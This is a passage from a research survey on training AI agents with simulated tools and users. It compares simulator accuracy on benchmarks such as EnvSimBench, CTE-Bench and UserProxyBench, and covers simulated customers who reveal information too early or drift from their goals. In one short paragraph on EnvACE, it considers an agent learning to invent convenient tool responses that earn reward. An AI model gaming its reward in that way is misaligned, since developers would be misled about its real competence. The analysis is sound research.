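The simulators described so far are general-purpose models following a prompt. Developers can also train a model as a simulator by recording a real environment and fine-tuning the model on triples of a state, an action and the state that followed. This training stores the tools' behaviour in the model's parameters, but recent changes, such as what a customer has just done to her order, must still be given in the prompt.

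The amount of data needed to train the model depends on how open the environment is. Li, Wang and colleagues report that the benefit of more data levels off at about 20,000 recorded trajectories in closed text games, while a simulator of general tools was still improving at 160,000. An action on a web page usually changes a small part of a very long text, so some developers train the model to predict only the change.

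A predicted response is hard to score by its wording, because it can match the real one almost word for word and still be useless, for instance if it gets the customer's whole order right but gives the wrong payment method. One method in the survey, BehR, therefore rewards the simulator when a fixed agent is about as likely to take the recorded next action after the predicted response as after the real one.

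A trained simulator has to learn from a real environment, so some of the work that simulation was supposed to save remains. The hope is to do that work only once. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes GTM, a universal tool simulator configured by a prompt. The survey also notes that tools are fairly easy to simulate, since their specifications already fix the form of each response and failures usually produce an error code.

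### One model in every role

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUSTEE, a system that trains agents without recorded conversations or commercial models. A single open model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, writes the tasks, simulates the user and the tools, and judges the result. In one experiment, the agent being trained also started as Qwen3-8B.

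For each task, the system draws tools from a collection of real web services, but it uses only their descriptions and never contacts the services. Qwen3-8B then writes a user's character, a goal, an opening message and a list of tools the agent should need. The task includes no starting data. During the conversation, Qwen3-8B answers the agent's tool calls and messages, and ends the conversation by leaving the user's reply empty. After the conversation, it awards 1 if the agent met all the criteria, 0 if it met most of them and −1 if it met hardly any or made a severe error.

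Because nothing is fixed in advance, TRUSTEE can adjust the difficulty as training proceeds. It raises a difficulty level, typically between 1 and 100, when a batch's average reward is high and lowers it when the average is low. At higher levels, the agent has more tools to choose from, the requests are vaguer and the judge applies more criteria. The agent's instructions also shrink from several paragraphs to "You are a helpful assistant". Under the published formula, the user is an expert up to level 49, a beginner up to level 99 and a complete novice only at level 100.

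The prompt for the simulated tools includes the user's goal, which a real database doesn't have. The database returns the same order record whether the customer wants to send back a lamp or change her address, but a simulator that has her goal may produce whatever data the goal requires. SimSAT's simulator also receives the task, and Lee and colleagues try to limit this effect by instructing it to make only 30 to 50% of the items in a list relevant.

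Simia-RL supports conversations between the agent and a user, as its published customer-service prompt shows, although Tang and colleagues write that it doesn't. The real difference from TRUSTEE is that Simia-RL depends on existing tasks, as they correctly point out.

EnvACE goes one step further and has no separate simulator. As Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, describe it, the agent writes a tool call, then switches roles and writes the response to its own call, then continues as if a tool had returned it. In their notation, h is the history so far, a the action, ô the invented response and π the model:

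aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, ACT)

ôₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, aₜ, REHEARSE)

Because the agent writes the tool responses itself, training updates it in both roles, as agent and as tool, based on how the episode ended. Depending on the task, the reward comes from code or from a model judge with a checklist. Each text's advantage is its episode's reward minus the average reward over all texts written in the same role. For example, if success earns 1 and failure earns 0, and one attempt succeeds after five tool calls while three others fail after one, two and two, then the average over the ten invented tool responses is 0.5. The five responses from the successful attempt each get an advantage of 0.5, which encourages them, and the other five each get -0.5, which discourages them.

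Xu and colleagues expect the agent to learn how its actions affect the world. Once trained, it can rehearse a task several times and take notes before using the real tools. But the reward depends on success in the task and doesn't directly measure whether the invented responses are realistic. If the agent, in its second role, writes that the order contained only a lamp, it no longer has to ask which item the customer means. Training could make such convenient responses more common, unless the judge rejects them or the habit doesn't earn reward elsewhere.

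### The case for simulating tools

Researchers have simulated tools for different reasons. ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to play tools such as email and banking so that researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without harming anyone. ToolAlpaca (2023) used simulated tools to produce about 3,000 training examples. The live web services behind one benchmark kept changing or disappearing, so StableToolBench (2024) used a language model to replace those that no longer responded.

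Safety is a good reason not to train agents on live services, but it doesn't favour simulators over executable copies, because a refund in a copy's invented database moves no real money either.

A stronger argument for simulation is that it can cover a wide range of tools. Adding a simulated tool takes only a description, and the simulator generates data when the agent requests it. Lee and colleagues paid less than 6 dollars for their 65 applications. They also found that one agent's success rate rose from 62.5% to 67.7% when its training data covered twelve fields instead of three, with the number of training conversations held at 3,524.

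Simulating tools saves less than it first appears, because language models can now write executable environments cheaply too. The tools in those environments run as ordinary code, whereas a simulator needs another language model call for every response. SimSAT's successful conversations contain about 27 tool calls on average, so a group of 16 such attempts would need more than 400 simulated responses. In TRUSTEE's experiments, four of the eight graphics processors only ran the simulator. However, Tang and colleagues report that training in EnvScaler's environments took much longer than training with a simulator, so executable tools are not always faster.

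Simulators can also give more helpful feedback than real software. In one of Li, Inan and colleagues' office tasks, the real calendar program returned a short, fixed failure message. The simulator's message said that the proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent fixed the conflict and earned the reward. Such feedback may speed up learning, but an agent that gets used to it won't have it in the real program.

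The best argument for simulating tools with a language model is that developers can't copy some services. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* lists cost, complexity, privacy and lack of access among the obstacles to using real environments. A hospital, for example, might publish the specification of its booking tools but not its patients' records. Other services are too open-ended to write as code. Li, Wang and colleagues recommend code for environments with fixed behaviour that a program can express, and a language model for those whose behaviour depends on broad knowledge of the world. They put tool interfaces in the first group. By that standard, a lamp shop should have a real database, and simulation makes more sense for services like web search.

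## Errors in simulated tool responses

A simulator may invent any detail that nothing has settled yet. It makes an error when its response conflicts with what is settled, such as the tool's rules, the call the agent has just made or the earlier conversation. These are the main types:

| Error | What happens | Example in the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | responses move away from what the earlier calls imply about the state | the agent returns the lamp, and ten calls later the order lists it as "delivered" again |
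| Contradiction within a response | parts of one response cannot all be true | an order lists a lamp for 40 dollars, a kettle for 60 dollars and a total of 110 |
| Invented rule | the simulator rejects a valid call for a reason that appears nowhere in the tool's rules | the return fails because the agent gave no receipt number |
| Invented record | the simulator adds something that nobody asked for | the confirmation includes a refund for a toaster |
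| Omitted side effect | the simulator makes the main change and leaves out others that belong to it | the lamp is marked as returned, but there is no refund |

Drift often starts with an action that produces almost no text. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* gives the example of an agent that deletes a file, report.txt, with a command that returns nothing informative. If the agent tries to read the file many turns later, it should get an error. A simulator that rereads the conversation may find the file's contents but no statement that the file is gone, so it has to infer the effect of the deletion and apply it in later responses.

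### Single calls with the code supplied

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators with prompts that each contained all the data as they stood before the call, the call itself and the tool's code. The simulator had nothing to remember and very little to invent, so it only had to work out what the code would do.

The test uses 400 tool calls from 167 environments. They were picked from a larger set of calls that an agent made in 191 executable environments from EnvScaler, with the data recorded before and after each call. For each of the 400 calls, the simulator wrote the tool's response and listed every addition, modification and deletion in the data. A program applied this list to the data from before the call and compared the result with the data the real code produced. The response and the resulting data were scored separately, and each counted as right only if it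 matched exactly.

In 100 of the calls, the data should have stayed the same, either because the call failed or because it succeeded without changing anything. In the other 300, between 1 and 12 things should have changed. Seven models took the test with their reasoning mode switched off:

| Model | State right when nothing should change | State right when something should change | Response right when something should change |
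|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 23.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.7% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 22.7% | 72.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 21.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 10.0% | 68.7% |

The near-perfect scores for unchanged data are weak evidence of accuracy, since a simulator that never changed anything would also score 100%. The very low response scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 are largely due to formatting. When the real tool returned a small structured record with a success flag and a message, these two models often returned only the message.

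One of the calls, verify_otp, checks a one-time passcode. A successful check had to change five fields, including a verification flag, the verification time and a mark that the passcode had been used. Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right response, but none of them got the state right. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 left out the verification flag and time. GPT-5.4 listed no changes. Qwen3.5 found all five fields but failed because its time was 34 seconds off.

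Another call, return_equipment, had to update four fields and add a record to a log. Most models left out the log record. Only GPT-5.4 got all four fields right. It also added the log record, but under a different key from the one the real code generated. Four models gave the equipment a plausible status that appears nowhere in the code. Missing entries like the log record were common. When a call should have made at least three changes, including at least one new entry, and a model got the state wrong, it had left out new entries 68 to 79% of the time. In the lamp shop, the refund is such an entry.

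The clearest cases of simulators inventing rules came from a call that submitted three wildlife observations, dated about eleven and a half days apart. The real code accepted all three. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within one minute of each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them because of their latitudes (38.75, 69.3 and 27.18), which were all valid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 accepted the observations but stored some details incorrectly.

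DeepSeek-V3.2 also invented a record. The agent had requested a trend analysis of a single stock, Toyota. The model updated Toyota's figures correctly, then added a complete analysis of Sony and reported that it had processed two stocks. Liu and colleagues classify this as a contradiction, but the response and the data agree with each other, so a check for internal consistency would miss the error. Finding it requires comparing the response and the data with the agent's call.

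A model simulating a tool doesn't always use the data it is given. In one prompt, the data listed a task as in progress, and the agent asked to mark it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected the call, responding that the task was "already completed". MiniMax-M2.7 responded that the task did not exist, and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded that it depended on another task. Real task managers do reject calls for such reasons, and Liu and colleagues think that the models' general knowledge of this kind of software probably overrode the data in the prompt. If so, the knowledge that lets a model simulate a tool from a short description also leads it to add rules that the tool doesn't have.

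### Right responses with wrong data behind them

In most of the models, the response was right far more often than the state. An appendix to *EnvSimBench* shows how often the two came apart. It takes only the calls where a model got the state wrong and gives the share in which the response was still exactly right:

| Model | 1 change due | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 89% | 89% | 86% | 85% | 90% | 58% |
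| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 78% | 82% | 87% | 75% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 89% | 84% | 66% | 79% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 70% | 72% | 63% | 73% | 72% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 14% | 28% | 19% | 35% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 29% |

The main text gives a lower range, 50 to 64%, for GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on calls with three or more changes, but the appendix table, combined with the published scores for larger updates, implies at least 69% for GPT-5.4 and 75% for GLM-5. The lower range fits the appendix as a share of all calls with three or more changes, including those where the state was right, so the main text probably describes it wrongly. Either way, a correct response is weak evidence of a correct state.

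The agent can't detect these errors when they happen, because it reads only the response. If a simulated shop confirms a return but never records the refund, the agent has no reason to try again. It may discover the mistake several calls later, when it looks up the order and finds no refund. The mistake may also never appear in the conversation but still affect the reward.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 might be safer simulators because their wrong states more often come with a wrong response, which a monitor could notice. This is not very convincing. When a call should have failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the state right every time but the response right only 15% of the time, so a monitor would have raised mostly false alarms. A monitor also needs the correct response for comparison, which a purely simulated environment doesn't have.

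The harm from an error in the state depends on where the simulator keeps the state. Simia-RL keeps no separate record of a refund, so it must later infer the refund from the conversation. A model that omits side effects even when a prompt explicitly asks for them will probably also miss some when inferring them. If a simulator does keep a separate record and the record is wrong, every later response may be consistent with the error.

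### How strict the test is

Exact matching counts some harmless differences as errors. A model can't predict the second at which the real code ran, and a simulated timestamp that is 34 seconds off wouldn't matter for training an agent. Such values, which the code generates as it runs, appear in 23 to 28% of the failures on calls with at least three changes, which isn't enough to explain the low scores. GPT-5.4 got the state right in 19% of those calls. Its score would rise to about 42% if every failure involving such a value were counted as correct, even when the model made other mistakes. This is the highest corrected score among the six models for which Liu and colleagues give the figures.

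A human or model judge could be more lenient. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team's paper on simulators trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions, includes a benchmark in which a model judge compares the simulated response with the real one and scores it on five qualities, including factuality and consistency. This avoids failing a response over its wording. But the judge scores only what the agent would see, so it would give full marks to the six models that wrote the right response to verify_otp.

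It is also easy to read too much into the number of changes. Liu and colleagues call the drop in accuracy a "state-change cliff", but accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the number of changes grows. Some of the groups are also very small. They therefore ran a second test with 100 calls for each number of changes. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best:

| Changes due | Calls in the first test | State right | State right in the second test |
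|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 | 16 | 6–50% | 6–24% |
| 8 to 12 | 34 | 3–21% | 0–6% |

The recovery at seven changes appears in both tests. Liu and colleagues found that nearly all the large updates that models got right in the first test were repetitive. One call, for example, blocked ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar, which counts as ten changes but follows a single pattern. In contrast, each of the five changes in verify_otp requires separate reasoning. The kind of change therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number.

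In the second test, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the right response to all 100 calls with three changes but got the state right for none of them. In the first test, it got the state right for 24% of such calls. A difference this large suggests that the scores for any one group depend as much on which calls were sampled as on the model.

Liu and colleagues repeated the first test with reasoning switched on, which might help because predicting what code will do is a step-by-step task. When something should change, the models got between 19.0% and 24.7% of the states right, compared with between 10.0% and 23.0% without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 10% to 19%, while every other model's score changed by less than three points.

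The reference answers come from EnvScaler's environments, where Wang and colleagues found that bugs are common. When a bug makes the code behave unreasonably, a simulator that gives a sensible response fails the test. This is a fair test of whether a model can follow code, but it could make the models look like worse simulators than they are.

### Why simulators did so much better in text games

Some researchers report far higher accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, had language models predict the next response in five text-based environments, and in two of them their simulators were right about 99% of the time. The survey that Li and colleagues published the following year repeats this figure for "structured environments". Here are the exact-match scores for a single step:

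| Environment | Best general model, shown three examples | 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (an online shop) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (web services) | 0% | 48.9% |

The 99% applies only to simulators trained on recordings from the same game, with 40,000 trajectories for each. General models with a prompt did much worse. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 35% in ALFWorld and 13% in SciWorld. In *EnvSimBench*, every environment was new to the simulator, and training helped less. A small model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on other environments got 45.3% of all states right, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven general models.

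The games are also easier to predict. ALFWorld and SciWorld follow fixed rules, and the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including things the player could not see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. For TextWorld, it received no such description and was much less accurate, though this is partly because the game can describe one situation in several ways.

Most importantly, the two studies score different things. *From Word to World* counts a prediction as correct if it matches the text the player sees and a flag for whether the task is finished, and doesn't compare any hidden data. The closest equivalent in *EnvSimBench* is the response score, which was between 64% and 82% on state-changing calls for the five models without formatting problems. These scores are still well below 99%, but much closer to it than the state scores of 10% to 23%.

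The StableToolBench row is the most relevant to training customer-service agents, because its responses come from web services of the kind that simulated tools imitate. Exact matching is an especially harsh test there, because two responses can express the same content in different words. The fine-tuned simulator scored 79% on word overlap with the real responses, a measure that penalizes both missing and extra words, while the general models scored at most 14%.

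### How errors accumulate

Even a simulator that is right 99% of the time makes a mistake in many long conversations. If each response is right with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, then the probability of n responses without an error is:

P(no error in n responses) = pⁿ

With p = 0.99, the probability that 30 responses in a row are all correct is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. With p = 0.95, it is about 0.60 after 10 responses, and about a quarter of conversations with 27 tool calls, roughly the average number in SimSAT, would be free of errors.

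Real errors are not independent, and this can change the result in either direction. An error stays in the conversation, where it can cause others. If the simulator wrongly lists the lamp as "delivered", it may then also get the refund and the account balance wrong. But errors also tend to cluster in difficult episodes, so more of the other episodes have none. Suppose every response is right in half of all episodes, which are easy, and each response in the other half is right 90% of the time. The average accuracy is 95%, and 67% of episodes have no errors in ten responses, compared with 60% if errors were independent.

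Li and colleagues tested longer episodes by letting agents play in a simulator and then repeating the same actions in the real game. They divided the success rate of the repeated actions by the agents' success rate when playing the real game directly. A ratio near 1 means that actions chosen in the simulator succeed in the real game about as often as actions chosen there. The ratio for one of their simulators averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, so small errors had little cumulative effect there.

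Some of the gaps behind these averages are large. When GPT-4o-mini played TextWorld inside this simulator, it appeared to finish every game, but the same actions finished only 69% of the real games. The simulators had learned from recordings of a stronger agent, GPT-4o, and weaker agents did things that those recordings rarely contained. In a smaller experiment in SciWorld, training the simulator on recordings from four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. These errors matter for reinforcement learning because an agent that is still learning also does many things that a competent one would not.

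The online shop was the hardest of the four environments to simulate over a whole episode, with an average ratio of 0.67. Li and colleagues attribute this to the search results, which are too varied to predict. When they started each episode with real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Apparently, once the simulator had a real list of products, it could handle what a customer did with them.

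### Forty calls in a row

An agent can succeed in an episode despite several wrong tool responses, so success is a lenient measure of their accuracy. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) instead scores every response. The benchmark contains six small Python services, including a bank, a shopping cart and a booking system. A model receives a service's code, a record of earlier calls, and one change to the code or the stored data, such as a new limit. It then predicts the responses to 40 further calls, one at a time, and a program checks each prediction against the real service.

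In the version closest to a simulated tool, the model sees its own earlier predictions instead of the true responses. This table gives the share of the 255 test cases in which every response up to a certain point was exactly right. The last column shows what DeepSeek V4-Flash would have scored if every response had been as likely to be right as its first one and errors had been independent:

| Responses so far | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek, if independent |
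|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.7% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 53.7% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 25.5% | 22.7% | 12.2% | 12.9% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | almost 0% |

The typical case went wrong at the second or third response. For all four models, though, more cases reached the tenth response without an error than the simple formula predicts. Errors did cluster, and the formula underestimates how many long episodes stay free of errors, at least for simulators with low accuracy.

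Zhang also measured how much the models' own mistakes lowered their accuracy. DeepSeek V4-Flash got 75% of all responses right when each prompt contained the correct earlier responses, but 58% when it contained the model's own predictions instead. The other three models' accuracy fell by 20 to 32 percentage points. Even 75% is modest, because running the old program without the change would have matched 76% of the responses.

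The models still got some responses right after their first error. Between the 21st and the 40th call, 24% to 54% of their responses were exactly right. They were much better at predicting whether a call would succeed or fail than what it would return, and even with their own mistakes in the prompt, they predicted success or failure correctly 69% to 88% of the time. An agent often needs to know little more than whether a call succeeded to choose its next step, though a wrong balance or order status could easily mislead it.

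Reasoning helped more here than in *EnvSimBench*. Zhang ran DeepSeek V4-Flash with and without reasoning and scored only the responses affected by the change to the service. With the correct earlier responses in the prompt, reasoning raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. When the prompt left out all responses after the change, the model had to work out the results of the intervening calls itself, and reasoning raised accuracy only from 25% to 35%. Reasoning seems to help more with working out one step from known data than with keeping track of many steps. It helped little in *EnvSimBench* even though the data were also known there, perhaps because the models had to give a complete and exact list of changes.

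The test may be harder than ordinary simulation because these services all change their behaviour partway through, which a shop's tools would rarely do during a conversation. It is also easier in one way, since the models could read the code.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, compared simulation with and without exact rules, and with newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The models had to predict how small invented worlds would develop over time. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it penalizes both changes that a model missed and changes that it made up. These are the averages for seven models at the start and at the end of an episode:

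| What the model received | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules, no true state along the way | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| A rough description, no true state along the way | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| A rough description, and the true state after each step | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The exact values are uncertain because there were only six worlds and several models had just one run in each setting, but the pattern agrees with Zhang's. Predictions get worse with distance when a model relies only on its own earlier predictions, but hardly worsen when it sees the true state after every step.

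Most simulated tools fit the middle row, because the simulator has a description of each tool but not its code, and nothing corrects it during the conversation. Chen and colleagues also found that models with only a rough description were fairly good at predicting which rules would apply but poor at predicting the resulting values. In a simulated shop, this kind of error would be a refund of the wrong amount. The comparison is limited, though, because a shop that exists only in the simulator has no correct refund amount until one first appears in a response.

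## How simulated users work and depart from their instructions

Even an executable environment usually needs a simulated user, because some of what the agent needs is not in any database. The lamp shop's records show that a customer bought a lamp and a kettle, but only she knows which she wants to return. The agent may also need her consent before it changes anything.

Working with a customer is a difficult part of the job, and developers would remove it if they wrote all this into the task description, as they do in a coding sandbox. Sierra tested that setup on the phone-support tasks of τ²-bench by giving the agent a written summary of the problem and control of every tool. When the agent had to work through a simulated customer instead, GPT-4.1's success rate fell by about 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by about 25. An agent can practise working with a customer only if someone answers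 it, and training systems such as *MUA-RL* (2025) put a simulated user inside the reinforcement-learning loop.

### A private brief and a stop signal

The simulated user in τ-bench follows a private brief. τ²-bench divides the brief into the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what the customer doesn't know, and instructions for the conversation.

One retail brief describes a customer, Ivan Hernandez, who wants to know when his order will arrive. He knows his user ID but not his email address. If the order hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the shop can't cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order and get the money on a gift card. If that is impossible too, he doesn't want to cancel anything. These conditions fix in advance what he will accept, so the state check can have a single target.

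The user and the agent take turns. On each of its turns, the user's model reads general guidelines, the brief and the conversation so far, then writes one message. It must not invent anything and must treat whatever the brief leaves out as unknown. It must also wait "for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it."

The model that plays the user ends the episode by writing a stop marker once the user's goal is met. τ²-bench has two more markers, one for when the agent transfers the customer to a human and one for situations that the user's instructions don't cover. The environment computes the reward from the data as it stands when the episode ends, so a marker that comes one message too early can make a good attempt fail. In an example from Sierra, the agent asked the customer to confirm some changes to an order. The customer's reply contained both the confirmation and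 the stop marker, so the episode ended before the agent could make the changes.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user can't decide against its own goal. Ivan Hernandez, a simulated customer, can turn down a refund to his credit card because his instructions cover that case, but he can't lose interest halfway through.

### A customer who operates a phone

In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the user also has tools, 30 in total, half for reading the state of a phone and half for changing it. The phone is a small database with ordinary code on top, like the shop's database, but the agent can't access it and learns about it only from what the user writes.

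In one task, code turns on the phone's airplane mode and dislodges its SIM card before the conversation starts. The customer, John Smith, reports that his phone shows "No Service". The agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. The model simulating the customer calls a tool that returns the phone's full network status, including that the SIM card is invalid, but it passes on only the two things the agent asked about. The agent has him turn off airplane mode, which doesn't restore the signal. It then asks about the SIM card and has him reinsert it, which does. Code computes the reward by checking whether the phone has service.

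The user must not call a tool unless the agent asks, and must take one action at a time and report what the tool returned. The researchers at Sierra expected these limits to make the user more reliable, because the phone's code determines what happens after each action. They had two annotators read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the user. The annotators found user errors in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones, but only 16% of the telecom ones. Errors made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the retail ones and 6% of the telecom ones.

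### Returning the lamp with two kinds of customer

Suppose two simulated customers have the same brief for the lamp return. The brief contains the customer's email address, the order number, the item, her payment method (a credit card), and her willingness to accept a refund to that card.

The first customer writes only that she wants to return something. The agent asks for her email address and finds her account, which lists several orders. It asks for the order number and fetches that order, which contains a lamp and a kettle. She tells it which one she wants to return. The agent explains that the refund will go to her credit card, asks whether to go ahead, and files the return after she agrees.

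The second customer states her whole brief in her opening message and says the agent can go ahead. The agent looks up her account, because the business rules require it, and files the return.

| What the agent needs | Customer who waits for questions | Customer who opens with everything |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | the agent asks | in the first message |
| Order number | the agent asks | in the first message |
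| Item | the agent fetches the order and asks | in the first message |
| Payment method | in the order record | in the first message |
| Consent | the agent explains the refund and asks | in the first message |
| Questions asked | 4 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 3 | 2 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 |

Both agents leave the database in the same state, so a state check gives both full reward. But the second agent never opened the order. It took the payment method from the customer's message, so the refund would have been wrong if she had misremembered it. GRPO can only encourage what the agent did, so it can't encourage asking questions here, because the agent asked none.

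The second customer's fault is *premature disclosure*, in which a simulated user gives information before the agent asks for it. Real customers do this too, but it is a fault here because the brief's guidelines forbid it and the task was meant to make the agent find things out.

### Grading the user separately from the agent

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how often simulated users break their instructions and what effect this has. Seven models each played the user once in each of 375 tasks from the τ-bench family (114 in telecom, 114 in retail, 50 in airline and 97 in banking). GPT-5.5 was always the agent.

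Claude Opus 4.8 wrote between four and eight criteria for each task. Every criterion had to quote the passage of the brief or guidelines behind it, and had to concern only the user's behaviour. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user. If c is 1 when the user meets a criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the grade for episode i with m criteria is:

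fᵢ = cᵢ₁ × cᵢ₂ × … × cᵢₘ

The fidelity score is the average of these grades, which is the share of episodes in which the user met every criterion. A single slip fails the whole episode. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a user that met each one 97% of the time would have a fidelity of only about 0.84 if its slips were independent.

| Model playing the user | Fidelity | Fidelity in telecom | Agent's mean reward | Cost of the user per episode |
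|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.864 | 0.711 | 0.796 | 5.6 cents |
| Gemma-31B | 0.845 | 0.781 | 0.737 | 1.8 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.778 | 0.474 | 0.784 | 18.4 cents |
| Gemma-26B | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 1.5 cents |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.752 | 0.737 | 0.720 | 0.6 cents |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.612 | 0.254 | 0.779 | 2.5 cents |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.599 | 0.325 | 0.644 | 1.4 cents |

The agent was the same in every row, but its mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. One simulated user, GPT-5.4-mini, accounts for half of that range; without it, the lowest mean reward would be 0.720. The differences were larger in the retail and airline tasks and smaller in telecom and banking. In retail, the reward ranged from 0.588 to 0.886, far too wide a gap to be chance, even with one run per task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect, up to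 9 percentage points, from changing the user's model on τ-bench's retail tasks.

A high reward for the agent doesn't show that the simulated user followed its instructions. The agent did better with Qwen3.6-35B as the simulated user than with Gemma-31B, although Qwen3.6-35B broke its instructions in more than twice as many episodes. Across all the simulated users, the user broke its instructions at least once in 24.4% of the successful episodes.

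In telecom, the reward was almost useless for finding episodes in which the simulated user violated its instructions. In 39.7% of all episodes, the agent succeeded even though the user committed a violation. Together with the average reward and fidelity, this figure implies that the agent succeeded in about 89% of the episodes with a violation and 93% of those without one.

In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found an even higher rate of flawed successes with different users and criteria. Between 48.1% and 60.6% of the successes with standard kinds of simulated user contained a violation, compared with 33.6% for a user they designed to keep an explicit list of what it still has to do. The higher figures aren't surprising, because the users were open models, some of them quite small, and the twelve criteria included formatting. In retail, the kind of user that τ²-bench provides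 broke a constraint 44.8% of the time, left part of its goal unfinished 18.5%, and made something up 16.1%.

Their results also show that a better-behaved user can raise or lower the agent's success rate. With the largest model playing the user, the new design raised the agent's success rate from 50.4% to 64.4% in retail but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.4% in airline. A user that forgets part of its goal makes the agent fail, while one that reveals too much can help the agent succeed.

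### Which tasks have the least reliable users

Jain and Sandhu found the most violations in telecom, where the annotators at Sierra had found the fewest errors:

| Type of task | Conversations with a user error (Sierra) | Episodes with a violation, average of seven users (Jain and Sandhu) |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 22% |
| Retail | 40% | 18% |
| Telecom | 16% | 45% |

All seven users had their lowest fidelity in telecom. The two studies used different models and also counted different kinds of errors. More than half of the retail errors Sierra recorded were breaches of the conversation's structure, such as combining a message with a tool call, and its error types don't include premature disclosure. Jain and Sandhu counted premature disclosure but had no category for structure. Giving the user a real phone to operate may well prevent some mistakes, but it doesn't stop the user from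 disclosing information too early. The customer in the SIM card task gave his name and number when the agent asked for them. In another telecom episode, Qwen3.6-35B played the same customer and opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002."

Another way to limit errors is to give the simulated user a smaller role. In *MultiVerse* (2026), which was designed with τ²-bench's error rates in mind, the user mostly answers direct questions, using a short list of hidden facts. The drawback is that it does little else. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which the agent can ask a simulated user for help, a manual review found only 4 wrong replies among 312. Changing the model that played the user had little effect on the agent's score, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

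### Premature disclosure and goal deviation

Jain and Sandhu sorted the violations into four groups. Premature disclosure, the most common with 480 cases, includes volunteering a phone number and telling the agent what is wrong before the agent has investigated. Goal deviation, with 134 cases, means the user stops too early, accepts an outcome its brief rules out, or gives up on its goal. In the other two groups, the user makes something up or withholds something the agent has asked for.

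The agent's success rate was on average 51.5 percentage points lower in episodes with goal deviation than in episodes without it, when compared separately for each user and type of task. For premature disclosure, the average difference was only 4.3 points, and in the typical comparison the agent did slightly better with premature disclosure than without it.

The user's behaviour only partly explains these differences. An agent that is already failing may lead the user to accept less than its instructions call for, and hard tasks probably make both agent failures and user deviations more common. The figure may therefore overstate the harm from goal deviation. But a large effect is plausible, because a user that accepts the wrong product or leaves before the agent has acted often makes the correct final data unreachable.

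Premature disclosure changes the conversation much more than the reward. Among successful episodes, the agent made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user disclosed too much. The direction was the same for all seven users. Some of the gap could come from the tasks, if users disclose too much mainly in short ones. But the gap is consistent with the lamp case, where the agent skipped the order lookup because the customer had already told it what the order contained.

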